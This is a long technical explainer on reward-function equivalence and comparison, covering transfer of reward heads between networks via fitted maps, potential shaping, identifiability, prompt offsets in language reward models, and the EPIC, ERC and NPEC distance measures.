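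With an affine map, the reward head must be transformed by the rule for functionals. If M predicts B's hidden states from A's, B's head w becomes Mᵀw in A's coordinates. This amounts to translating A's hidden state into B's coordinates and scoring it with B's own head.

Examples can't determine how a fitted map should treat directions in which they never vary. After centring, 1,000 responses span at most 999 of 4,096 dimensions, and any rotation of the other 3,097 fits equally well. This is easy to miss because the software still returns one complete rotation. If B's head has weight along the unseen directions, the carried head's scores on new responses depend partly on an arbitrary choice. Ridge regression hides the same problem by mapping those directions to zero. Even with more examples than dimensions, the data may not fully determine the map, because the hidden states may vary along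 only a few directions.

### Five digit classifiers

Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, tested this procedure on five networks that classify MNIST handwritten digits, each 512 neurons wide and differing only in random seed. They trained the networks until neural collapse, a late stage in which the hidden states of each class cluster around their average and the class averages spread out evenly. They call the network that supplies the head the donor and the network whose hidden states it is applied to the recipient. The five networks form 20 ordered donor-recipient pairs.

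When given the donor's own hidden states after rotation, the carried head reproduced the donor's outputs almost to machine precision. The algebra guarantees this result, so it is only a check on the code. On held-out images, the reconstruction's relative error was about 13% among the first three networks and 12% to 19% across all 20 pairs.

To test whether undetermined directions caused the error, Truong and Phan kept the determined part of each rotation and randomised the rest. The outputs hardly changed. Even with 1,000 fitting images, the hidden states spanned only 45 to 50 of the 512 dimensions, so most of the rotation was undetermined, but the heads put almost no weight on the undetermined directions. This may not hold for a language reward model, whose hidden states retain much more from pretraining.

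Truong and Phan then tested whether a carried head still reveals its donor. For each digit, they averaged the head's ten outputs over the recipient's hidden states, which gave a 10 × 10 "fingerprint". They made a template for each donor from 1,000 images and a query from 1,000 others, subtracted the recipient's average template from both, and matched each query to the nearest template. All 20 matches were correct, whereas guessing among the four possible donors would get five right on average. Of the 120 ways to label the five donors, only the true one matches this well, so p = 1/120 (0.0083), the lowest value possible with five networks.

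An earlier version of the analysis had a leak because it subtracted the average query from the queries, so each query influenced its own correction. Truong and Phan found this and reran the analysis, subtracting the templates' average from both queries and templates. Distances to the correct template rose from at most 0.0001 to between 0.004 and 0.028. The smallest margin over a wrong donor fell only slightly, from 0.884 to 0.862, and all 20 matches stayed correct. A fingerprint made only from each class's accuracy identified donors at the chance rate of 25%.

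The perfect result shows that carried heads differ repeatably, but not how much of the difference comes from what the donors learned. After neural collapse, the class averages over two sets of images are nearly identical, so almost any stable difference between the carried heads would be enough to match them. A poorly fitting rotation produces such a difference, because a pair's template and query both depend on the same rotation.

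Truong and Phan's evidence concerns only the detection of a donor's signature. They distinguish this from transplanting the signature into another network, and both of these from the signature persisting when the recipient resumes training. Likewise, telling two carried reward heads apart wouldn't show that installing one gives the recipient its donor's preferences.

### Probes and steering directions between language models

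Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions between language models from three families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts, then used the maps to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment by the rule for functionals, and steering directions by the rule for displacements.

The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. The carried steering directions kept 44–93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, with two concepts each).

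However, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker set in advance, mostly because steering kept between 50% and 80% of its effect. The cases also aren't independent, since all involve the same three models. Part of the gap may also come from the measure, because the models' own probes were close to perfect, which compresses differences among good probes. On a scale without that ceiling, carried probes kept 65–79%, and steering kept less than the probes did in nine of 12 cases.

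A reward head is a functional, so the result for probes is a relevant and encouraging precedent. But telling true answers from false ones is a coarser task than ranking two good responses. The maps also explained only 13–47% of the variance on the concept texts, compared with 48–70% on new neutral text. Anyone transferring a reward head between models should therefore fit the map on prompts and responses like those the head will score.

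A reward head carried from one model to another may give correct scores without showing which components produce them. Nadaf measured how far each component of Skywork's model writes along the reward head, and how much the score changes when that component's activations are replaced with those from another response. The rank correlation between the two measures was −0.26, so components that wrote further along the head tended, if anything, to affect the score less.

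### Unaligned transfer can have the opposite effect

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a model can use hidden states rotated from another model. They gave an English model a prompt about one country's capital and a model of another language a prompt about a different country's capital. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the second model's hidden states at the country's name with the rotated states from the English model. They checked whether this made the capital of the English prompt's country more likely. They ran the test with French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese models, using 870 pairs of countries for each language.

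| Replacement | Share of pairs where that capital became more likely |
|---|---|
| Receiving model's own hidden states for that country | 76–98% |
| English hidden states, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vectors with the English model's mean and covariance | about 50% |
| English hidden states, not rotated | below 50% |

Without the rotation, the transfer did worse than random noise, and more often than not it made the intended capital less likely. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the raw hidden states act as a coherent signal in the wrong basis. A reward head moved without alignment could fail the same way.

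These percentages count any rise in the capital's probability, so they don't measure how often the model would name it. Zhou and colleagues also chose the starting layer for each language partly to maximise the rotation's success. When they fixed the layer and tested six more kinds of fact between English and German, the rotation still beat random vectors every time, though the smaller sets left some doubt. They had fitted the rotations on representations of whole sentences, so success at a single word in a different task is good evidence that the maps weren't specific to the fitting data.

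### Agreement up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how changes in hidden states affect models' outputs. Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to an earlier one, averaged over many texts. If u is the vector that scores a word at the output, with the final normalisation's gains folded in, then Jᵀu is the direction in the earlier layer that most increases the word's score. The same calculation would work for a reward head, but they tested no reward models.

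Working with 17 language models from five families, they fitted rotations on the vectors of 6,000 words and used them to map the vectors of 300 other words from one model to another. They added each mapped vector to the receiving model's hidden states and recorded the effect on 2,499 other words. In late layers, these side effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vector. The best linear map reached 0.78, and a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs got about zero.

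Across language models, an image generator and image classifiers, rotations recovered 81–92% of the steering that the best linear map achieved. This doesn't mean that the models are the same apart from a rotation, because even the best linear map sometimes transferred little. Between language models and image classifiers that had never learned from text, a vector carried over by a rotation had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector, and one carried over by the best linear map had only 23–27%.

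Murphy and Brostow explain part of the result by normalisation. They argue that with the gains folded in, the residual stream can't absorb a stretch or shear, so the angles inside a model are meaningful. This doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar angles, and removing normalisation from a small image classifier didn't reduce the rotation's share of the transfer. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that models trained on the same world learn the same relations among concepts, but they don't test this.

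### Controls for a fitted comparison

Fitting a map produces some agreement even between unrelated data. Murphy and Brostow found a Procrustes similarity of 0.77 for word vectors in late layers, but shuffling the pairs still gave 0.40. *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems* (2026) helps explain why. It proves that random Gaussian matrices, which normally average to zero, average to a positive multiple of the identity matrix if each is first given its best rotation.

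Unrelated hidden states can score higher on Procrustes similarity than on CKA. If two unrelated sets of hidden states vary equally in d directions, and there are many more responses (n) than directions, their Procrustes similarity averages about 0.85√(d/n). With 100 directions and 10,000 responses, this is 0.085, while CKA is about 0.01. Procrustes similarity is higher because noise creates many small singular values, which CKA shrinks by squaring them.

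| Control | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Test the map on responses to new prompts | The map fits only its own examples |
| Refit after shuffling responses within each prompt | The fit comes from noise, or from the models telling topics apart |
| Substitute a random rotation, or a random direction of equal length | Any change of that size has the same effect |
| Compare the carried head's scores with the donor's actual scores | The hidden states match but the rewards don't |

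The check on actual scores is essential for reward models. In the earlier example, two models share a feature with variance 100 but score responses by unrelated features, b in model A and c in model B. The best rotation matches the shared feature and explains 98% of the variance. It must then match c with either b or −b, because no other direction is left. B's head, carried into A's space, therefore has a cosine of 1 or −1 with A's head, even though the two models' actual scores are uncorrelated. The sign depends on chance correlations in the sample.

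A better test is to run new responses through both models and, within each prompt, correlate the carried head's scores on A's hidden states with B's own scores. A high correlation may still reflect preferences the models already shared. For example, Skywork's model and ArmoRM are accurate enough on Nadaf's curated pairs that they must agree on at least 87.7% of them. The carried head should therefore match B's scores more closely than A's own head does, especially on pairs where the two models disagree. Training a new linear head on A's hidden states to predict B's scores would show how well any linear head could do.

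A brief search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used a fitted map to move a reward head from one language model to another. Nadaf's library compares how scores form across the layers of two reward models but does not move a head between them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) aligns the hidden states of two domains, such as English and Korean text, inside a single reward model, so that preferences learned in one apply to the other. The closest precedent is a 2026 study by Gorbett and Jana, cited by Sadeghi and Becker, that used an affine map to decode one language model's final hidden states through another's output head. This is the same operation, except that an output head produces a score for every token in the vocabulary and a reward head produces only one.

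## When two reward functions count as the same

The deciding check compares the two models' scores, however well a fitted map matches their hidden states. Scores are also partly arbitrary, in a way that the choice of coordinates doesn't affect. Two reward functions can assign different rewards to every transition and still rank all policies in the same order. In a task that never ends, all four changes below preserve that order. The last column gives their effect on a policy's expected return.

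| Change to the reward R(s, a, s′) | New reward | Effect on expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | cR, with c above 0 | multiplies it by c |
| Constant shift | R + c | adds c/(1 − γ) |
| Potential shaping | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | subtracts the average of Φ over start states |
| S′-redistribution | any R′ with the same average over next states, for every state and action | none |

The potential Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. If every state has the potential −c/(1 − γ), shaping adds c to each reward, so a constant shift is a special case of shaping when γ is below 1.

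Adding a constant to every reward can change the optimal behavior in tasks that can end. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal. Skalse and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the potential to be zero in terminal states, where an episode ends. With that rule, the shaping above adds c to ordinary steps and c/(1 − γ) to the last one, which compensates the agent for the later rewards of c it gives up by finishing.

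S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. In the earlier example, two equally likely next states had rewards of 0 and 2 instead of 1 each. S′-redistribution also allows any change to the reward for an impossible transition. For example, a reward of a million for passing through a wall doesn't affect a robot that can't do it, but it greatly changes the raw distance between two reward functions.

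### Why shaping cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The proof is short because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Over T steps they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁), the second subtracts it, and the same happens at every later state until only the two ends remain. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the final state shrinks to zero as T grows. In tasks that end, the zero potential of terminal states removes it. The return G therefore becomes

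G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

A policy does not affect the starting state, so shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount and preserves the ranking of all policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares shaping to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its endpoints. It also draws an analogy with gauge transformations, the source of Cain's term for changes of basis.

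Bonuses that don't cancel over a round trip can reward the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle can keep gaining points forever by going back and forth. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, whose simulated cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal fixes the problem because a step back then loses the 3 bonus points as well. The round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

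Shaping can make a reward function much easier to learn from. If Φ(s) is the best return achievable from s, the immediate shaped reward already accounts for the future, and an agent can choose well without planning ahead. Ng, Harada and Russell used rough estimates of this quantity, such as negative distance to a goal, and found that doing so could substantially reduce learning time. So reward functions that rank all policies identically can still differ in how long training takes.

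### The policy-ordering theorem

Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, scaling and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state.

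A geometric argument makes this plausible. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of each transition's reward times the expected number of times the policy makes it, with later occurrences discounted. The return is therefore linear in these discounted counts. If two linear functions rank all the achievable sets of counts in the same order, then on those sets one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The multiple corresponds to positive scaling of the reward. After scaling, the two rewards can differ only in ways that shift every policy's return by the same amount, and shaping and S′-redistribution together account for all such differences.

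Most of what a reward function specifies does not affect the ranking. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. S′-redistribution leaves only 40 averages, one for each state-action pair, and shaping removes one more dimension per state, which leaves 30. One of these 30 dimensions is the overall scale. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a general formula that agrees with this count. An ordinary distance between two lists of 400 numbers may therefore mostly reflect differences that do not affect the ranking. Canonicalisation addresses this by replacing each reward function with a fixed representative of its equivalents.

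Having the same optimal policies is a much weaker condition than ranking all policies the same way. If three actions are worth 3, 2 and 0, lowering the second to −50 doesn't affect an agent that always takes the best action, but it greatly affects one that sometimes takes the second. Skalse and Abate proved that optimal policies do not in general determine the full ranking unless the environment has only one state and two actions. Because practical training often stops short of the optimum, Skalse and colleagues suggest that preserving the whole ranking may be prudent.

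### One environment or all of them

The policy-ordering theorem applies to one environment with one discount. S′-redistribution depends on the probabilities of the next states, so it may not preserve the ordering of policies once those probabilities change. Shaping doesn't depend on them, so *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) treats reward functions that differ only by shaping as equivalent even under new dynamics.

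Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based may make a suboptimal policy look best. They assumed that nothing is known about the dynamics, but designers usually know something. In a maze, for instance, they may not know where the walls are but know that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping is often still the only safe addition. This holds if, whenever a state could lead to either of two next states, the known facts leave open the possibility that the agent can choose between them.

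Two reward functions can rank policies the same way in every environment even when no combination of shaping and positive scaling turns one into the other. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an action can lead back to the same state or on to another. One reward function gives 1 for staying and 0.5 for moving, the other gives 0.5 for staying and 1 for moving, and both give 0 for everything else. In any environment where either outcome can occur, a policy does better under both functions the more often it takes this action, so both rank policies the same way. This is compatible with the 1999 result, which is about additions that are safe for every reward function, whereas these two functions agree because of their particular form.

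A change of discount makes even shaping unsafe. Suppose a reward function includes shaping for γ = 0.9 and someone uses it with γ = 0.99. The added term is then

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.09Φ(s′).

The part in brackets doesn't change how policies are ranked at the new discount. The remaining term, −0.09Φ(s′), is a reward or penalty for entering a state, and because Φ is arbitrary it can have any size and either sign. Skalse and Abate proved that after any change of discount, however small, two reward functions that were equivalent before can rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders, unless actions have no influence on what happens next. They proved the same for a change in the dynamics of even a single state. These are worst cases, and a learning algorithm that favours simple reward functions might avoid them, but the training data alone do not rule them out.

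### What each kind of data determines

Different kinds of training data leave different parts of a reward function undetermined. Skalse and colleagues worked out what would remain undetermined even with unlimited data of each kind, if the data arise the way the learning algorithm assumes.

| Data | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every trajectory | shaping with Φ = 0 in all start states |
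| Comparisons of trajectories, with Bradley-Terry errors | shaping with the same Φ in all start states |
| Preferences between lotteries over trajectories | the same, plus positive scaling |
| Demonstrations by an agent that usually picks better actions | any shaping, plus S′-redistribution |
| The full set of optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps exactly these actions optimal |

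The first three kinds of data also don't determine the reward on transitions that the agent can never reach. In the fourth row, the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's long-run value), where β measures how consistently it picks the best action. A related model, in which the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, leaves the same ambiguity about the reward.

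Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward function is used for. Every type of data in the table is enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. The types in the first four rows are also enough to rank every policy there, but a list of optimal actions is not. Demonstrations from either kind of noisy agent are enough for that ranking, but they are too ambiguous to guarantee even an optimal policy in a different environment.

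Error-free comparisons may reveal only the order of outcomes, which can be too little information even to find an optimal policy. Suppose an annotator always prefers outcome A to B and B to C. The values of A, B and C could be 3, 2 and 0, or 3, 1 and 0. An agent must choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, which is worth 1.5 on average in both cases. It should take B under the first set of values and gamble under the second, but no number of comparisons between the three outcomes would show which set is right.

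The intended use also affects how realistic the assumed model of human behaviour has to be. A researcher might infer a reward function by assuming that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. According to Skalse and Abate, the result has the correct optimal policies as long as the demonstrator takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. It ranks all policies correctly only if the demonstrator is exactly Boltzmann-rational, although the researcher can be wrong about β. People almost certainly don't meet the stricter condition, so a reward function inferred from their behaviour is more reliable for identifying the best policies than for ranking the others.

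*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) later makes a similar distinction between uses. It considers agents that choose at random in the way the second model assumes. The logarithm of such an agent's action probabilities, log π(a | s), always works as a reward function that explains its behaviour. If an agent goes left 73% of the time and right 27%, the rewards are −0.31 and −1.31. This explanation adds almost nothing, because it only restates what the agent does. But if the model is right, this reward equals the agent's true reward up to shaping and S′-redistribution, so it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies under the same dynamics and discount.

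To single out one reward function, the same work adds a convention, for example that doing nothing earns zero in every state. In the left-right example, setting the reward for going right to zero makes the reward for going left 1. Comparing policies doesn't require the convention, but predictions about new dynamics or a new discount depend on it, as does any interpretation of the rewards as what the agent values. If doing nothing is pleasant in some states and painful in others, those predictions can be wrong even though the reward function fits the behaviour perfectly.

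### Prompt offsets as shaping

When a reward model scores language-model responses, the prompt x is the start state, the response is the only action, and the episode then ends. The terminal state has zero potential, so the shaping term is −Φ(x), which is constant for each prompt. A prompt offset c(x) is therefore potential shaping with Φ(x) = −c(x). S′-redistribution has no effect because the score does not depend on a random next state.

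This also explains why preference data for language models determine less than the table above suggests. In the table, comparisons force the potential to be the same at all start states, because the theorem assumes that annotators also compare trajectories with different starts. Annotators of language-model responses don't compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a tax calculation, so each prompt keeps its own offset, as Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

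A correlation computed over many prompts can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose model A scores two responses to one prompt 2 and 1, and two responses to another prompt 0 and −1. Model B gives the same scores, but shifted by −5 on the first prompt and +5 on the second.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, first response | 2 | −3 |
| Prompt 1, second response | 1 | −4 |
| Prompt 2, first response | 0 | 5 |
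| Prompt 2, second response | −1 | 4 |

Both models score the first response to each prompt 1 point higher than the second. But the correlation over all four responses is −15/√(5 × 65) = −0.83, which looks like strong disagreement. Subtracting each prompt's mean score turns both columns into 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, and the correlation becomes 1.

Large offsets can also create false agreement. If two models both give high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, their scores may correlate strongly even though they rank the responses to every prompt in opposite orders.

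### Do the offsets carry information?

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether offsets are meaningless and should always be removed, using the common task of filtering a dataset. A developer pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring ones as training data, so the offsets affect which responses are kept.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the helpfulness of responses from 0 to 4. Each prompt had four responses. For each of six reward models, they kept the 30% of responses that the model scored highest. To remove the offsets, they had two small language models write 12 more responses to each prompt. They then subtracted the average score of these from the scores of the original four, which can't change how the four rank.

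With the raw scores, the selected responses had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would give 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73. Subtracting the prompt averages lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The largest drop, for one of Skywork's newer models, removed about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection. The subtraction changed half of that model's selections, and the new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the ones they replaced.

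The subtraction did harm because some prompts had better responses than others. About 26% of the variation in the human ratings lay between prompts, and the raw scores captured part of it, with the models' mean scores for each prompt correlating at 0.40 to 0.58 with the mean ratings. After the subtraction, a mediocre response to a prompt that the small models handled badly could score higher than an excellent response to one they handled well, so the selection shifted from prompts with good responses towards prompts with poor ones.

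Results on other tasks were similar. On a test of whether responses followed explicit instructions, the subtraction lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. For news summaries, it lowered the share of key facts covered for five models, though not always clearly, and made almost no difference for the sixth, ArmoRM.

The algebra shows that any offset gives the same loss, but training still settles on one, and that one can be informative. A plausible explanation is that a network that learns to reward, say, correct and complete answers within each prompt applies the same features to all prompts, so a prompt with four good answers gets four high scores. The argument against comparing raw directions had the same weakness, since it also showed only what the loss allows and not what training produces.

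The offsets also contain much that is unrelated to quality. On HelpSteer2, a successor dataset, the human ratings hardly varied between prompts, but differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores. The subtraction also removes more than a pure offset, because the average score for a prompt depends partly on how well the two small models answered it. Replacing them with a third model made the loss smaller. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against removing prompt averages before filtering this kind of data, but it doesn't show how much of an offset is information and how much is accident.

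### Training the offsets

Ratings can determine what comparisons leave open. If a reward model learns to predict ratings by minimising the squared error, its loss on the responses to one prompt splits into two parts:

loss = (error in the differences between responses) + (mean score − mean rating)².

A prompt offset changes the second part but not the first. In the earlier hierarchy, ratings are like exact returns, which fix the potential of the start states.

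Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used this split to test whether the second part helps. They trained three versions of reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on HelpSteer ratings. One version used the full loss, one left out the second part, and one kept it but shuffled the mean ratings among the prompts. They then used each model to select 30% of the responses to 1,123 new prompts.

At the larger size, responses selected by the model with correct means were rated 0.118 points higher on average than those selected without means, and 0.111 points higher than those selected with shuffled means. The gains at the smaller size were 0.095 and 0.122, and correct means did better with all five random seeds at both sizes. The models trained without means were slightly more accurate at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3% at the larger size), so better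 ranking within prompts can't explain the gain. Someone choosing between these models by the usual pairwise accuracy would have picked the one that was worse at filtering.

The benefit is modest on a scale from 0 to 4, and it may not lead to a better fine-tuned model. In a preliminary test, a language model fine-tuned on data filtered by raw scores was not detectably better than one fine-tuned on data filtered by scores with the prompt averages removed.

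Adding 10 to every score can change which responses pass a fixed cutoff such as "keep everything above 5", so even a constant shared by all prompts matters for that use. The same addition doesn't affect filtering that keeps a fixed share of a pool, because the same responses stay on top. In *Poolwise*, cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoffs kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models.

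Which differences to remove before comparing two reward models therefore depends on how the scores will be used. Subtracting prompt means is right when the scores will be used to choose among answers to one prompt. When they will be used to filter a dataset, it is better to compare which responses would be kept under each model. Models A and B in the example are the same reward function for a developer who picks the best answer to each prompt. But a developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four responses would keep both responses to the first prompt using A, and both responses to the second using B.

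## Measuring reward differences without shaping: EPIC

Subtracting each prompt's average removes a prompt offset from response scores. Potential shaping is harder to remove from rewards on transitions, because every reward contains the potentials of two states, and each state's potential affects the rewards of many transitions. Gleave and colleagues solved this with the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It replaces each reward function with a canonical version that shaping can't change, then measures how closely the two versions correlate. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) call EPIC the first method to compare reward functions without training policies while ignoring differences that leave the optimal policies unchanged.

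### How the potential cancels

The canonical version of a reward function R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γE[R(s′, U, S′)] − E[R(s, U, S′)] − γE[R(S, U, S′)].

Lower-case letters describe the transition in question. S and S′ are independent random states with the same distribution, U is a random action, and E is the average over them. E[R(s, U, S′)] is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and next state are random. The last term is the same for every transition.

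Now suppose someone shapes R with a potential Φ whose average over states is m. Each term changes as follows:

| Term | Amount that shaping adds |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′) | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| + γE[R(s′, U, S′)] | γ²m − γΦ(s′) |
| − E[R(s, U, S′)] | Φ(s) − γm |
| − γE[R(S, U, S′)] | γm − γ²m |

The four amounts add up to zero. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount. The formula subtracts that average, so the change cancels.

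C(R) is R plus a constant and a shaping term whose potential is the average reward for leaving each state. Canonicalising therefore doesn't change which policies are best.

The cancellation works for any distribution of states and actions, but some distributions make the canonical version sensitive to errors in individual rewards. Gleave and colleagues showed that an error of size λ in the reward for a single transition can change the shaping that the formula applies by up to λ(1 + γp)qp′, where p and p′ are the probabilities of the transition's first and second states and q is the probability of its action. With 100 equally likely states and four equally likely actions, this is about 0.25% of the error. If the distribution concentrates on a few states, one bad value can distort the rewards of many other transitions, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions.

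### A two-state example

Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and a discount of 0.9. The reward R is 1 when the next state is B and 0 otherwise, regardless of the current state or action. The potential used to shape R is Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10, and both states are equally likely.

| Transition | R | Shaping term | Shaped R | Canonical version of either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
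| A to B | 1 | −9 | −8 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 10 | 10 | −0.5 |
| B to B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Across the four transitions, R and its shaped version have a correlation of −0.62. The shaped version seems to punish the very move that R rewards, from A to B. To canonicalise it, we need the average reward for leaving A, which is −4, the average for leaving B, which is 6, and the overall average, which is 1. The move from A to B then becomes

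−8 + 0.9 × 6 − (−4) − 0.9 × 1 = 0.5.

For the unshaped R, all three averages are 0.5, so the canonicalized reward for the same move is 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.5. The canonicalized rewards also match on the other three transitions, so the EPIC distance is 0.

Canonicalising the original R just subtracts its mean, because R depends only on the state entered. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) proves that this holds for all such rewards, so comparing them with EPIC requires only an ordinary correlation. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses this shortcut to compare predicted rewards with true ones. It correlates the two within each trajectory and averages the results, so it would not detect changes in the predictor's scale or offset between trajectories.

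Canonicalising also requires a reward for every combination of state, action and next state, and data often lack most of them. In an example from Nyanhongo and colleagues, a 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If the data in the two-state example lack the move from B to A, and we average over the remaining three transitions, the distance between R and its shaped version rises from 0 to 0.86.

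A trained reward model can score even impossible transitions, since it outputs a number for any input. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose because they may become possible in another environment. But *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward is often inaccurate on inputs so unlike its training data.

### From canonical rewards to a distance

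Canonicalising doesn't remove differences in scale, so EPIC compares the canonical rewards by their Pearson correlation ρ, which ignores positive scaling and constant shifts. The correlation runs over a coverage distribution of transitions, such as those a random policy makes. EPIC then converts it to the Pearson distance,

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This is half the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of canonical rewards after each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the scaled rewards are exact opposites. Uncorrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart rather than 1, and a distance of 0.1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.98.

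D is a pseudometric, so it obeys the triangle inequality. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this when the true reward is expensive to query, for instance because it comes from people. A benchmark's creators could pay once for a good stand-in and compare models against it. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward, any model within 0.1 of the stand-in is within 0.15 of the true reward.

EPIC gives a distance of 0 to rewards that differ only by scaling and shaping, which are equivalent in every environment with the same discount. It can therefore distinguish rewards that have the same optimal policy in one environment but not in others. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards, called Path and Cliff, on a 3 × 3 grid. An agent that moves reliably should take the same route under both. If the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour that gives up 1 point to avoid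 the risk of falling and losing 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27. Someone who only watched trained policies with reliable movement could have concluded that the rewards were equivalent.

In larger environments, the averages can't be computed exactly, so Gleave and colleagues estimate them from samples. They draw one batch of transitions for the correlation and another of state-action pairs for the averages, then query the reward for every pairing of the two. Batches of 4,096 require about 17 million queries. For simple hand-written rewards, 25 comparisons took 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals at most 0.023 wide. Training policies on the rewards instead would have taken about four hours.

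Most of the formula drops out for a language reward model. The episode ends after the response, so the next-state term is zero, and the last term is a constant that the correlation ignores. What remains is

r(x, y) − E[r(x, U)],

the score minus the prompt's average score over random responses. This removes any prompt offset. Taken literally, EPIC picks those responses without regard to the prompt, so a question about tax might be paired with a poem. The offset cancels just as well with an average over plausible responses to the prompt itself, which avoids scoring such nonsense.

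### Two rival measures

Gleave and colleagues had no earlier distance to test EPIC against, so they built two alternatives. One is episode return correlation (ERC), the Pearson distance between the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. It quantifies a comparison researchers already made by eye when they plotted one reward's returns against another's.

Shaping lowers an episode's return by the potential of its start state. If every episode starts in the same state, this shift is constant and doesn't affect the correlation (in tasks that end, the final state must also be fixed or have zero potential). If start states vary, so does the shift. Shaping both rewards with the same very large potential, positive in some start states and negative in others, pushes the correlation towards 1 however different the rewards are. Shaping them with opposite potentials of that size pushes it towards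 −1.

For a language reward model, ERC amounts to correlating raw scores across prompts. The two models in the earlier example have the same preferences, but their scores have a correlation of −0.83, so their ERC distance is 0.96.

The other alternative, nearest point in the equivalence class (NPEC), searches every rescaled and shaped version of one reward for the version closest to a second reward. The second reward must stay fixed, because if both could vary, shrinking both towards zero would make any two rewards arbitrarily close. NPEC then divides the resulting distance by the distance that a reward of zero would get in place of the first, so that the second reward's scale doesn't matter.

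NPEC depends on the order of comparison because it holds one reward fixed. Suppose shaping has no effect, one reward is 0 and 2 in two equally likely states, and the other is 1 in both. Halving the first reward gives 0 and 1, which differs from the second by 0.5 on average. But no rescaling of the second reward brings its average difference from the first below 1. After the division, NPEC is 0.5 when the first reward is rescaled and 1 when the second is.

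Computing NPEC is also difficult outside small environments, because finding the best potential requires training a neural network to represent it. If the training stops short of the best potential, equivalent rewards look different. For two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the estimates often exceeded 1, which the exact measure cannot do.

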